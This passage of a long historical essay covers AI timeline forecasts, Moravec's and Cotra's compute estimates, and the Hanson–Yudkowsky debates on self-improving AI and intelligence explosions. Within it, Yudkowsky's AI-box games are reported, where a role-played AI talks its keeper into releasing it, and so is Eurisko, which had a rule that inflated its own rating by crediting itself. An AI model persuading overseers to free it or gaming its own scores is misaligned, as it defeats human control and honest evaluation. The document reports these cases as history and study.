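- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if any computer does both before the end of 2029. A committee of three chooses the judges. Its members are the two men, or their representatives, and a third person who should hold a middle position.

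In 2014 a contest's organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and expected a long period of dubious claims. Later programs did much better. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked for five minutes to a person and a program at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where its researchers had expected judges to spot the program more easily. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

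These results count against Kapor's claim that a machine without a body could not imitate human experience well enough to fool people. They don't settle the bet, because two hours gives a well-chosen judge far more chances to catch a mistake than five minutes. The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

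### How much does a brain compute?

Sandberg, in a comment published in the same journal as Moravec's paper, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is flat because it has to receive an image, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and may compute much more in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to scale by number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But this ratio implies that Moravec's figure is too large, because a brain equivalent to only 1,000 to 10,000 retinas needs 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second.

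Sandberg's second estimate does support his conclusion. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, for a total of 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the brain needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one large one, so volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. He admitted that the retina might mislead in either direction. Evolution may have perfected it unusually well because vision is so important, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, and the rest of the brain may be better designed because it doesn't. Moravec refused to count signals, since a lot of signalling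 may produce little useful computation.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods for estimating the brain's computing power, including both of these. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain with the right software, but he could not exclude figures many thousands of times higher. His 10¹⁵ figure falls between Moravec's estimate and Sandberg's.

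### Trends that end

Moravec knew that engineers had been raising the standard objection to the second premise for decades. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced people warned that chips would soon overheat and that the light used to print them was too coarse. The industry solved these problems, and progress sped up. The solutions already existed in research laboratories, but the engineers perfecting the older methods had barely noticed them. Moravec thought the warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong.

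Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 debate on the singularity, distrusted this kind of reasoning. He and his son had once worked out when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko remembered forecasters extrapolating world population and then energy use, and growth in both slowed down. They next extrapolated expansion into space, but people turned their attention to computer memory and speed before that trend had time to slow down. He suggested that people are most excited by whatever trend is about to peak.

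Both men were partly right. Processors stopped getting much faster around 2005 because faster ones would have overheated. Manufacturers then put more processors on each chip, which suits neural networks. The amount of computing a dollar bought kept growing, though more slowly than in the 1990s. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that graphics chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two and a half years. The quantum devices that Moravec expected to replace ordinary transistors have not done so.

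### "Very fast insects"

The software premise attracted the most criticism. Dan Clemmensen, a reader of Moravec's paper, guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was already "merely" a small matter of programming. Chislenko explained why the programming might be a large task. If a program could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and computers became a million times faster over the next forty years, he thought people would have "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would require new design methods, which either slow humans or artificial evolution would have to find.

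Moravec replied with evidence from the history of computing. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran on machines of about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as prices fell. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. More powerful computers also changed how the software worked. Programs for reading printed text used hand-made descriptions of the parts of letters when computers reached 10 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS some could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If more powerful hardware makes learning practical, programmers do not have to design every ability themselves.

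Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that the successes Moravec cited, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on a program's knowledge, which a faster processor would not supply. Hanson also found it odd that, if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a government should dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

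Moravec responded to the second point with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers, each with a computer that costs as much as their salary, reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become powerful enough. If the government dismisses all but ten researchers and spends the money saved on hardware, the machines are powerful enough in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. This conceded much of Hanson's case, because the model now also had to include the number of trials needed, which Moravec could not give. Hanson asked for an equation relating successful trials to the number of researchers and their computing power. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

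Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, revived the objection in October 2011. He and Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, written for *Technology Review*, that software does not improve exponentially as hardware does. To write human-level software, they wrote, people would first have to understand human thought in detail. A "complexity brake" would slow that work, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen and Greaves thought the singularity, by which they meant superhuman machines and their runaway improvement, was very unlikely by 2045.

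Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes after compression, and about half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that most of the brain's complexity must come from repeated patterns and learning.

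The planning problem shows that software can improve quickly when researchers know exactly what they want the program to do, but they didn't know this for human-level AI. The genome argument is better, and Moravec and Bostrom had used versions of it. It shows that a short description of a learning brain exists, but a short program can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil relied on neuroscience for finding it in time. AI Impacts notes that he described brain-scanning resolution and data as doubling every year without showing how many more years of doubling would be enough.

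### Two ways to repair the third premise

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation described a way to reach human-level AI by copying a brain, without first understanding how it produces intelligence. Forecasters can follow progress on scanning, modelling and computing power separately. But this approach needs much more computing power, because researchers cannot simplify processes they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of simple signalling neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations per second, rising to 10²² if it included the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail and 10²⁵ if it also included their chemistry. On their assumptions about Moore's law, a million-dollar computer would reach these levels in about 2019, 2033 and 2044.

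The roadmap therefore gave the third premise a definite meaning, but it could not establish which level of detail would be enough, and scanning became another obstacle. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

The other repair started from evolution. Moravec had already argued in his exchange with Hanson that biological evolution produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures, so engineers should need only a feasible amount of trial and error. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution could not do.

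In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, a researcher then working with MIRI, and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Moravec counted only the failures on Earth. Even if intelligent life evolves on just one planet in a trillion trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will see that evolution succeeded there, because the other planets have no one to observe the failures. Our existence might therefore be due to extraordinary luck, which engineers could not count on repeating.

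How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. Intelligence is then probably easy to evolve, since many planets would have it. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is little evidence of how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence outside the human lineage. Crows and octopuses, for example, evolved considerable intelligence on separate branches. This suggests that evolution can produce that much intelligence fairly easily, but it leaves open whether the last step to human intelligence was a fluke.

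Shulman and Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution on a computer. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not provide enough power to simulate all the nervous systems that have existed on Earth. Researchers would need a search far more efficient than evolution, perhaps by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. Evolution therefore supported the claim that people could eventually find the software, but it provided little evidence about when.

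### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy included the cost of finding the software in the calculation itself. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would be able to run a humanlike program. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train one, since modern neural networks need enormous amounts of data. She used several "biological anchors", or comparisons with nature, for the total number of operations needed:

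- A human being takes about a billion seconds to reach the age of 32. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this makes 10²⁴ operations.
- All the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹.
- In between are estimates for training a network about as powerful as a brain. These depend on how much data such a network needs and how long it must wait to find out whether it has done well.

Cotra weighted each anchor, then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and corporate spending. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the effect of the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050.

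Yudkowsky attacked all such estimates in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. In one part of the essay, which is mostly imaginary dialogue, a younger Yudkowsky argues with Moravec, whose 1988 book had predicted supercomputers as powerful as a brain by 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and AI programs use resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the computing power AI requires depends on which algorithms people know, and that new discoveries can reduce it enormously at times nobody can predict from a chart. He also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away, which is how far off forecasters usually place human-level AI, as Platt had complained to Vinge.

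Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the anchors mainly to set limits on the date. If researchers could afford even a very wasteful method by a certain year, AI would probably not arrive much later than that. This is a sensible use of Cotra's report, and better algorithms would only bring the date forward. But it does not estimate the year AI will arrive, which was the report's original aim, and the limit still depends on the assumption that enough training will work.

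### What happened to the dates

The hardware forecasts were mostly accurate. In 2018 the fastest supercomputer passed Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second, within his range of 2015 to 2024. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling in January 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the home computer Moravec predicted arrived before 2030. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since a $700 graphics card in 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³, hundreds of times less than he expected $1,000 to buy.

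Kurzweil's mistake mattered less than it would have in Moravec's argument, because the price of a single machine turned out not to decide the date. Companies can train a program once on a huge computer and then copy it for millions of users, whereas Moravec had assumed that nobody would waste a supercomputer on imitating one person. Moravec described this kind of training in the same paper, with large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, that would learn from big collections of examples and pass on the results. But he did not conclude that such a computer would be worth buying long before its power cost $1,000.

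Training has already passed the lowest of Cotra's anchors, the computation in a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which is less than one lifetime, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, which is about 500 lifetimes. Training on this scale produced programs that hold convincing conversations and do part of the work of AI research, with less than a hundred-trillionth of the computation in the evolution anchor. However, passing the lifetime anchor did not immediately produce a machine with every human ability. Larger networks gained abilities that smaller ones did not have, which supports Moravec's claim that ability follows computing power and answers Chislenko's objection. Developers built these networks without waiting for neuroscientists to work out the brain's learning rules, which counts against the route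 to the software that Bostrom and Kurzweil expected. The networks learn by backpropagation, which Bostrom thought scaled badly.

Forecasters have since moved closer to the early dates. Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that models using computing trends now centre on the 2030s. According to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. Moravec's 2050 now looks late, and Kurzweil's 2029 is within the range forecasters take seriously, even though he was wrong about the price of the hardware and the source of the software.

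## The plan to build a self-improving AI, 1996 to 2005

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky, who published his first essay on the subject in 1996 at seventeen, wanted to make it arrive sooner. He argued that a machine able to redesign itself would probably go from below human level to far above it within a year, and he planned how to build one. By 2001 he had decided that its builders would first have to work out how to give it safe goals.

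### Doubling times that shrink

In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky asked what happens to Moore's law when computers do the research. He posted a short version on the Extropians list that November, which Hanson quoted in a reply. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. Computer power doubles every two years.
2. People produce each doubling, so a doubling takes two years of thinking at human speed.
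3. Once computers are as capable as human researchers, a doubling will take two years of the computers' own thinking.
4. Each doubling will therefore take half as many calendar years as the one before. All of them together will take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which computer power will be infinite.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

The total is finite because step 3 assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much thinking as the last. Since the computers also think twice as fast each time, each doubling lasts k/2 times as long as the one before, and for any k below 2 the total is 4/(2 − k) years. If k is 1.5, the computers' speed becomes infinite after eight years instead of four. If k is 2, every doubling takes two years, and if k is more than 2, each doubling takes longer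 than the last. The argument also assumes that research consists only of thinking. If every new generation of chips needs a factory that takes a year to build, infinitely many doublings take infinitely many years.

In 1996, Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that power would double every two subjective years. Another member of the list answered that the scenario begins only when computers already have human intelligence, and that speed alone is enough from then on. This dealt with the first objection but not the second. Eugene Leitl, also a member, rejected step 1 because the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising.

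Hanson returned to the argument in September 1998, in a message kept in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). By then he considered it the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that he had seen. But he objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and hardware was not doubling three times as fast. He also did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers the next year would halve the doubling time, and he asked if anybody had figures on this.

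The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that by the 2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, the work grew by roughly 15 percent each time. With a k of 1.15, the series still converges in under five years, so the growing difficulty of chip research would not by itself stop the runaway. However, the figure is based on the number of researchers, and twice as many researchers may achieve much less than the same researchers thinking twice as fast, and the calculation still leaves out the factories.

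Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the arithmetic to illustrate positive feedback, and that nobody could justify extending the doubling time for ever. He thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. In the essay, computers would match human brains around 2035 at the old rate of progress. But Yudkowsky now wrote that with as much computing power as a brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could probably build a superhuman AI within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

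### Seed AI and Eurisko

This confidence came from a design that Yudkowsky published in 1998 as *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He called it a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpasses people. Because a seed AI improves its own software, it can become more intelligent without new chips.

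His model was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat had written at Stanford University around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases", and could apply them to its own heuristics to invent better ones. Lenat used it to design circuits and a fleet for the 1981 national tournament of a space-war board game. Eurisko's design was a large swarm of small, slow, heavily armoured ships that no human player would have considered, and Lenat won. He won again the next year, although the organisers had changed the rules.

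Eurisko had serious limits. Lenat discarded the worst fleets by hand and credited himself with more than half of the victory. One rule the program invented earned a very high rating by finding valuable discoveries and listing itself among their discoverers. In each field, the program produced a burst of new ideas and then stopped producing new ones. Yudkowsky nevertheless considered Eurisko the only serious attempt at a whole artificial mind. He wrote in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate that he would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 percent when Lenat ran it.

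Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, used three quantities to describe how a seed AI would develop. Power is the computing power available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from that power, and intelligence is what it can do, including its ability to improve its own code. A gain in intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. If the gains shrink toward nothing, the AI has reached a bottleneck. If each gain produces another at least as large, the AI has passed what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point.

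He guessed that the last bottleneck would be the program's architecture, the way its parts fit together. Once a program understands its own architecture, it can write new abilities instead of only speeding up the ones it already has. Eurisko had stopped at about this point, because it could not program itself to work in a new field.

### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity Analysis* largely to answer More, whose comment in Hanson's debate had questioned two assumptions:

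- Once machines reach human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
- Once superhuman intelligence exists, everything will change within hours or days, or a few weeks at most.

More accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI. But he argued that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to make anyone more intelligent. A machine that thought very fast would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its speed would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. More thought the step to much higher intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

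He found the second assumption even more doubtful. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the first assumption the best objection so far. He answered that an AI with every human ability would already far surpass humans, because it would also have a computer's strengths. He imagined Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, able to wonder about a move and have a million positions checked in a fraction of a second. An AI could also have a module for understanding programs, as people have a visual cortex for understanding images. Yudkowsky compared human programmers, who lack such a module, to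 blind people painting a picture dot by dot. He argued that an AI with this module would write code, including its own, much better than the people who built it.

He then strengthened More's case by pointing out that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be where every mind gets stuck. Yudkowsky replied that genes, rather than people themselves, wire human brains, through a process far less intelligent than a person. The human level is where that process stops, so it doesn't show where a mind that rewrites itself would stop.

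The result also depends on how much computing power the AI needs. If the first seed AI is crude and uses a hundred times as much power as a brain, it can shoot far past human level as soon as it learns to use that power efficiently. If the seed AI is efficient from the start and runs on a tenth of a brain's power, it might stay at human level until computers improve, which Yudkowsky thought would take ten years at most. He considered a sudden jump more likely, but his analysis did not rule out a soft takeoff, since a ten-year wait at human level would be one.

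### The easiest ideas first

Hanson's comment in the same debate attacked the feedback loop itself. People imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter, he wrote, and they assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. The engineer's intelligence then becomes infinite in a finite time, as computer power does in Yudkowsky's arithmetic. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder. Hanson gave several examples:

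- Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of each further year of schooling eventually falls.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly.
- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.
- Computers made chip engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips also became harder to design.

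Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list for most of September 1998. On the 8th, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not on earlier cases of growing intelligence, in which whole societies had improved together, mainly through many small gains. Yudkowsky answered that he was reasoning from his design, because no earlier case was relevant. He argued that evolution had improved humans, but nothing in nature had improved itself. He expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and thought that AI research had progressed in the same way, with a few big successes among many useless failures. He named five successes, including neural networks and Eurisko.

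Hanson replied that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big insights and now had to collect a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, which is why he started Cyc. Hanson also thought that breakthroughs in human history had sped up growth without causing a sudden jump. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

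Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong," since Cyc had failed to reach its main goals. He summed up each of his five successes in a sentence, and noted that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. The list did not convince Peter McCluskey. He wrote that researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1940s, and that it was still hard to prove that work had brought AI any closer.

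Later events support Yudkowsky on this point, since modern AI is built on neural networks, not collections like Cyc. But the networks became powerful through bigger computers, more data and thousands of small refinements, which fits Hanson's account of how progress happens. Yudkowsky had allowed for slow improvement of this kind, but only when people intervene or add computing power. The steady progress of the 2010s came from these sources, so it does not show what happens when an AI does most of the work of improving itself.

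By 27 September Hanson had put his argument in its clearest form. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out any particular idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to test more and more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort to carry out. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

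Yudkowsky welcomed this argument as the kind he had wanted to hear, though Hanson pointed out that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI of fixed intelligence would behave this way. He compared a seed AI to a person on a ladder, whose arms grow longer at each rung. The person keeps climbing until a rung is out of reach, and after a few failed tries hangs there until someone helps. In *Fwd: AI big wins*, a message of 1 October, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that each jump in intelligence gives the AI a new list of ideas that the less intelligent version could not have thought of.

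This is a good answer to the claim that the ideas must run out, but it does not show that the new lists are long enough. In another message that day, Yudkowsky tried to show this mathematically. He wrote that if the rate of improvement depends on the AI's present level, the curve must be either flat or sharp. He was wrong, because a rate proportional to the level gives ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time that can be a week or a century. Yudkowsky used that equation for technological progress in the same message.

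They also disagreed about how to settle such questions. Yudkowsky thought people could test Vinge's idea only by examining a specific AI design, because arguments between competing analogies could never be resolved. Hanson found Yudkowsky's design too unusual and obscure to represent what Vinge had meant. Yudkowsky could not run the design, so his readers had to trust his judgement of how it would behave.

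### A target date

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path to the singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He called the plan "an interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it. He said that 2010 was not the most likely date.

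Yudkowsky based the date on nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. He believed that a war fought with such machines could kill everyone and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent such a war, so AI had to come before nanotechnology. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005.

The 2010 date was a deadline based on a forecast of nanotechnology, rather than a forecast of AI. The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. Nobody had built a general-purpose nanotechnological machine by 2010, and nobody has since. A deadline also doesn't show how hard the work is, and the evidence that a seed AI was possible by 2010 was still Yudkowsky's confidence in his own design.

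He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write, and hoped to spread the work over a whole industry, as had happened with the web. The main stages were:

1. Volunteers write Aicore, a free program that supplies general reasoning, and Flare, a programming language that AIs can easily read and annotate. Anyone who wants to use Aicore for a task such as analysing cash flow adds a module on that subject.
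2. Companies adopt the software because it makes their own programs cheaper to write and debug. Their money and programmers improve it further.
3. Copies of the AI around the world share the rules and modules they have learned.
4. The AI learns to read and rewrite any program, including its own machine code.
5. A research team turns the best version into a true seed AI, called Elisson, and runs it on a supercomputer.

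Yudkowsky estimated that starting the project would cost about $100,000, and that it needed $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He also planned for failure. If a government banned AI research, the programmers could move to Australia or China or continue anonymously. In case nanotechnology came first, he thought people should already have designed survival stations in space and a crude seed AI that could make up for its stupidity by running on enormously powerful nanotechnological computers.

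Yudkowsky worried that the copies in stage 3 might make all the easy discoveries in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen. Hanson had raised this objection the year before, and Yudkowsky's only answer was that the later stages would bring real intelligence. He also called source code the natural domain of AI and expected a programming assistant to be the product that companies would pay for. Programming did become one of the first profitable uses of large language models in the 2020s, although the models learned it from examples instead of using hand-designed modules.

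Yudkowsky soon dropped the industry from his plan. In a note added after he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. A private team would now build it in three stages without releasing the code, and the old plan would be a fallback. In a publication of about 2001, the institute predicted that its final AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

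### From speed to safety

In 1998 Yudkowsky did not think that a seed AI needed protection against bad goals. In his comment in Hanson's debate, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. He reasoned that if anything is truly good, a superintelligence will be better than people at discovering it and more likely to act on it. He thought it was dangerous for programmers to impose goals, because an AI told to "serve humans" might reinterpret "serve" or "humans". He believed the AI should begin with no fixed goals and work out by logic what was worth doing.

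He later traced his change of mind to a small doubt about whether there was an objective good for the AI to discover. If there wasn't, its builders would have to give it another goal. He thought this case unlikely and meant to cover it as a precaution, but the problem looked harder the more he worked on it.

The result was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document in which Yudkowsky tried to design a goal system that would make an AI benefit people and not harm them. Its main idea was that the AI should treat its programmers' instructions as evidence about the right goals, not as the goals themselves. An AI that knows its programmers can make mistakes has a reason to let them correct it. Yudkowsky also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would pause and call its programmers if it suddenly began to improve much faster. He still expected that a hard takeoff might last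 only days or hours. He had once seen this as a reason to hurry, but now he thought the builders had to solve the problem of goals before switching the machine on.

On the SL4 mailing list, members often suggested keeping a superintelligence in a sealed computer and only talking to it. Yudkowsky replied that it would persuade someone to release it. In March 2002 he tested this by playing the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours with Nathan Russell, a member who was sure he would never let it out. Russell let it out, and so did David McFadzean in a second game. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded them. Still, the games show that a person's certainty beforehand is a poor safeguard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested that the first superintelligence should aim at what humanity would want if people knew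 more and thought faster.

Yudkowsky described his earlier views as mistakes in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008. He wrote that he had realized the AI he once wanted to build could have destroyed the world. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

### How much the record matters

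In 2022 Yudkowsky was known for arguing that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. That June, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that many people adopted Yudkowsky's estimates partly because they trusted his judgement, so they should look at his earlier forecasts. Garfinkel considered two of them clear failures. Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to appear suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction unless someone prevented it, and in 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build a superhuman AI by about 2010. The nanotechnology forecast resembles Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI, since it also involves a sudden technology that kills everyone by default. Garfinkel added more disputable cases, including Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson,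 and concluded that people should trust his estimates less.

Some readers replied that it was unfair to count what Yudkowsky had written at about twenty and had since publicly rejected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that a forecasting record means little unless it is compared with other people's, and that hardly anyone else had made predictions about advanced AI for twenty years. He ranked Yudkowsky among the ten people in the world most worth deferring to on the subject.

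Kokotajlo's reply is the stronger one, because Yudkowsky rejected only some of his earlier beliefs. He gave up his predicted dates, his plan and the idea that a superintelligence would work out what is good on its own. He still believed in a hard takeoff, which he had defended against More and Hanson in 1998 and defended again ten years later. His poor record is a reason to distrust his confidence in that claim, but it can't show whether the claim is false.

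Yudkowsky had at least one later forecasting success. In February 2022 he gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, gave an 8 percent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

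## Reading the future from the history of economic growth

Hanson based his forecast on two million years of economic history, while Yudkowsky based his forecast of a hard takeoff on the design of one machine. Hanson thought the world economy might switch within the next century to a growth rate that would double it in weeks. In his account, many firms and machines would grow together, and no single project would need to pull ahead.

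### Hanson and Finney

During the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, Hanson had objected that processor speeds and economic growth had not risen together. Hal Finney answered him on the Extropians list on 7 September. He thought computers might have done little for growth because there was still too little computing power. He argued that, on current trends, the world's computers would have more power than all its human brains within a few decades. If programmers gave computers methods as good as human ones, and the computers' power then rose to a million or a billion times that of humanity, the ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor.

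Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could use them, which would cause a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back.

Hanson replied three hours later. He agreed that computers would make a difference, but saw no reason to expect one as large as Vinge claimed. If computing power determined growth and kept increasing at its present rate, the economy would double about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also thought Finney's shear was nothing new, because people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

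The two men disagreed less than it seems, because doubling every two years would already have meant growth seven or eight times faster than in 1998. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the list on 5 June, Hanson (1998) had also made the radical forecast that the economy might switch within about fifty years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. Two years later, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) admitted that he was basically predicting a "singularity", by which he meant a sudden jump in the growth rate.

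### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) explained where the forecast came from. He revised the paper several times in 2000, and the figures here are from the May version.

The paper is about world product, the total value of everything people produce. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it back to one million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so De Long worked from population estimates. In very poor societies, population grows faster when people have more to live on, and he used this relation to infer output per person. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced three old guesses about the time before 10,000 BC. Relying mainly on genetic evidence, he assumed there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

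Hanson then tried to describe the series as a few growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. The simplest way is to add up several exponential curves. A fast-growing curve can start too small to notice and eventually outgrow all the others. Four curves fitted the data well, but one, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson preferred a formula that controls the smoothness directly. If the old mode produces x and the new one produces y, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two are added. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and a value close to 0 makes the change very slow.

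With this formula, three modes were enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The first row covers the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson used as a stand-in for growth before there was a human economy. The change to farming was sharp, with an *a* of 2.4. Hanson thought this made sense because hunters and farmers competed for land. For the change to industry, *a* was only 0.094. Better farming had freed workers for industry, and industry had improved farming, so the two grew together.

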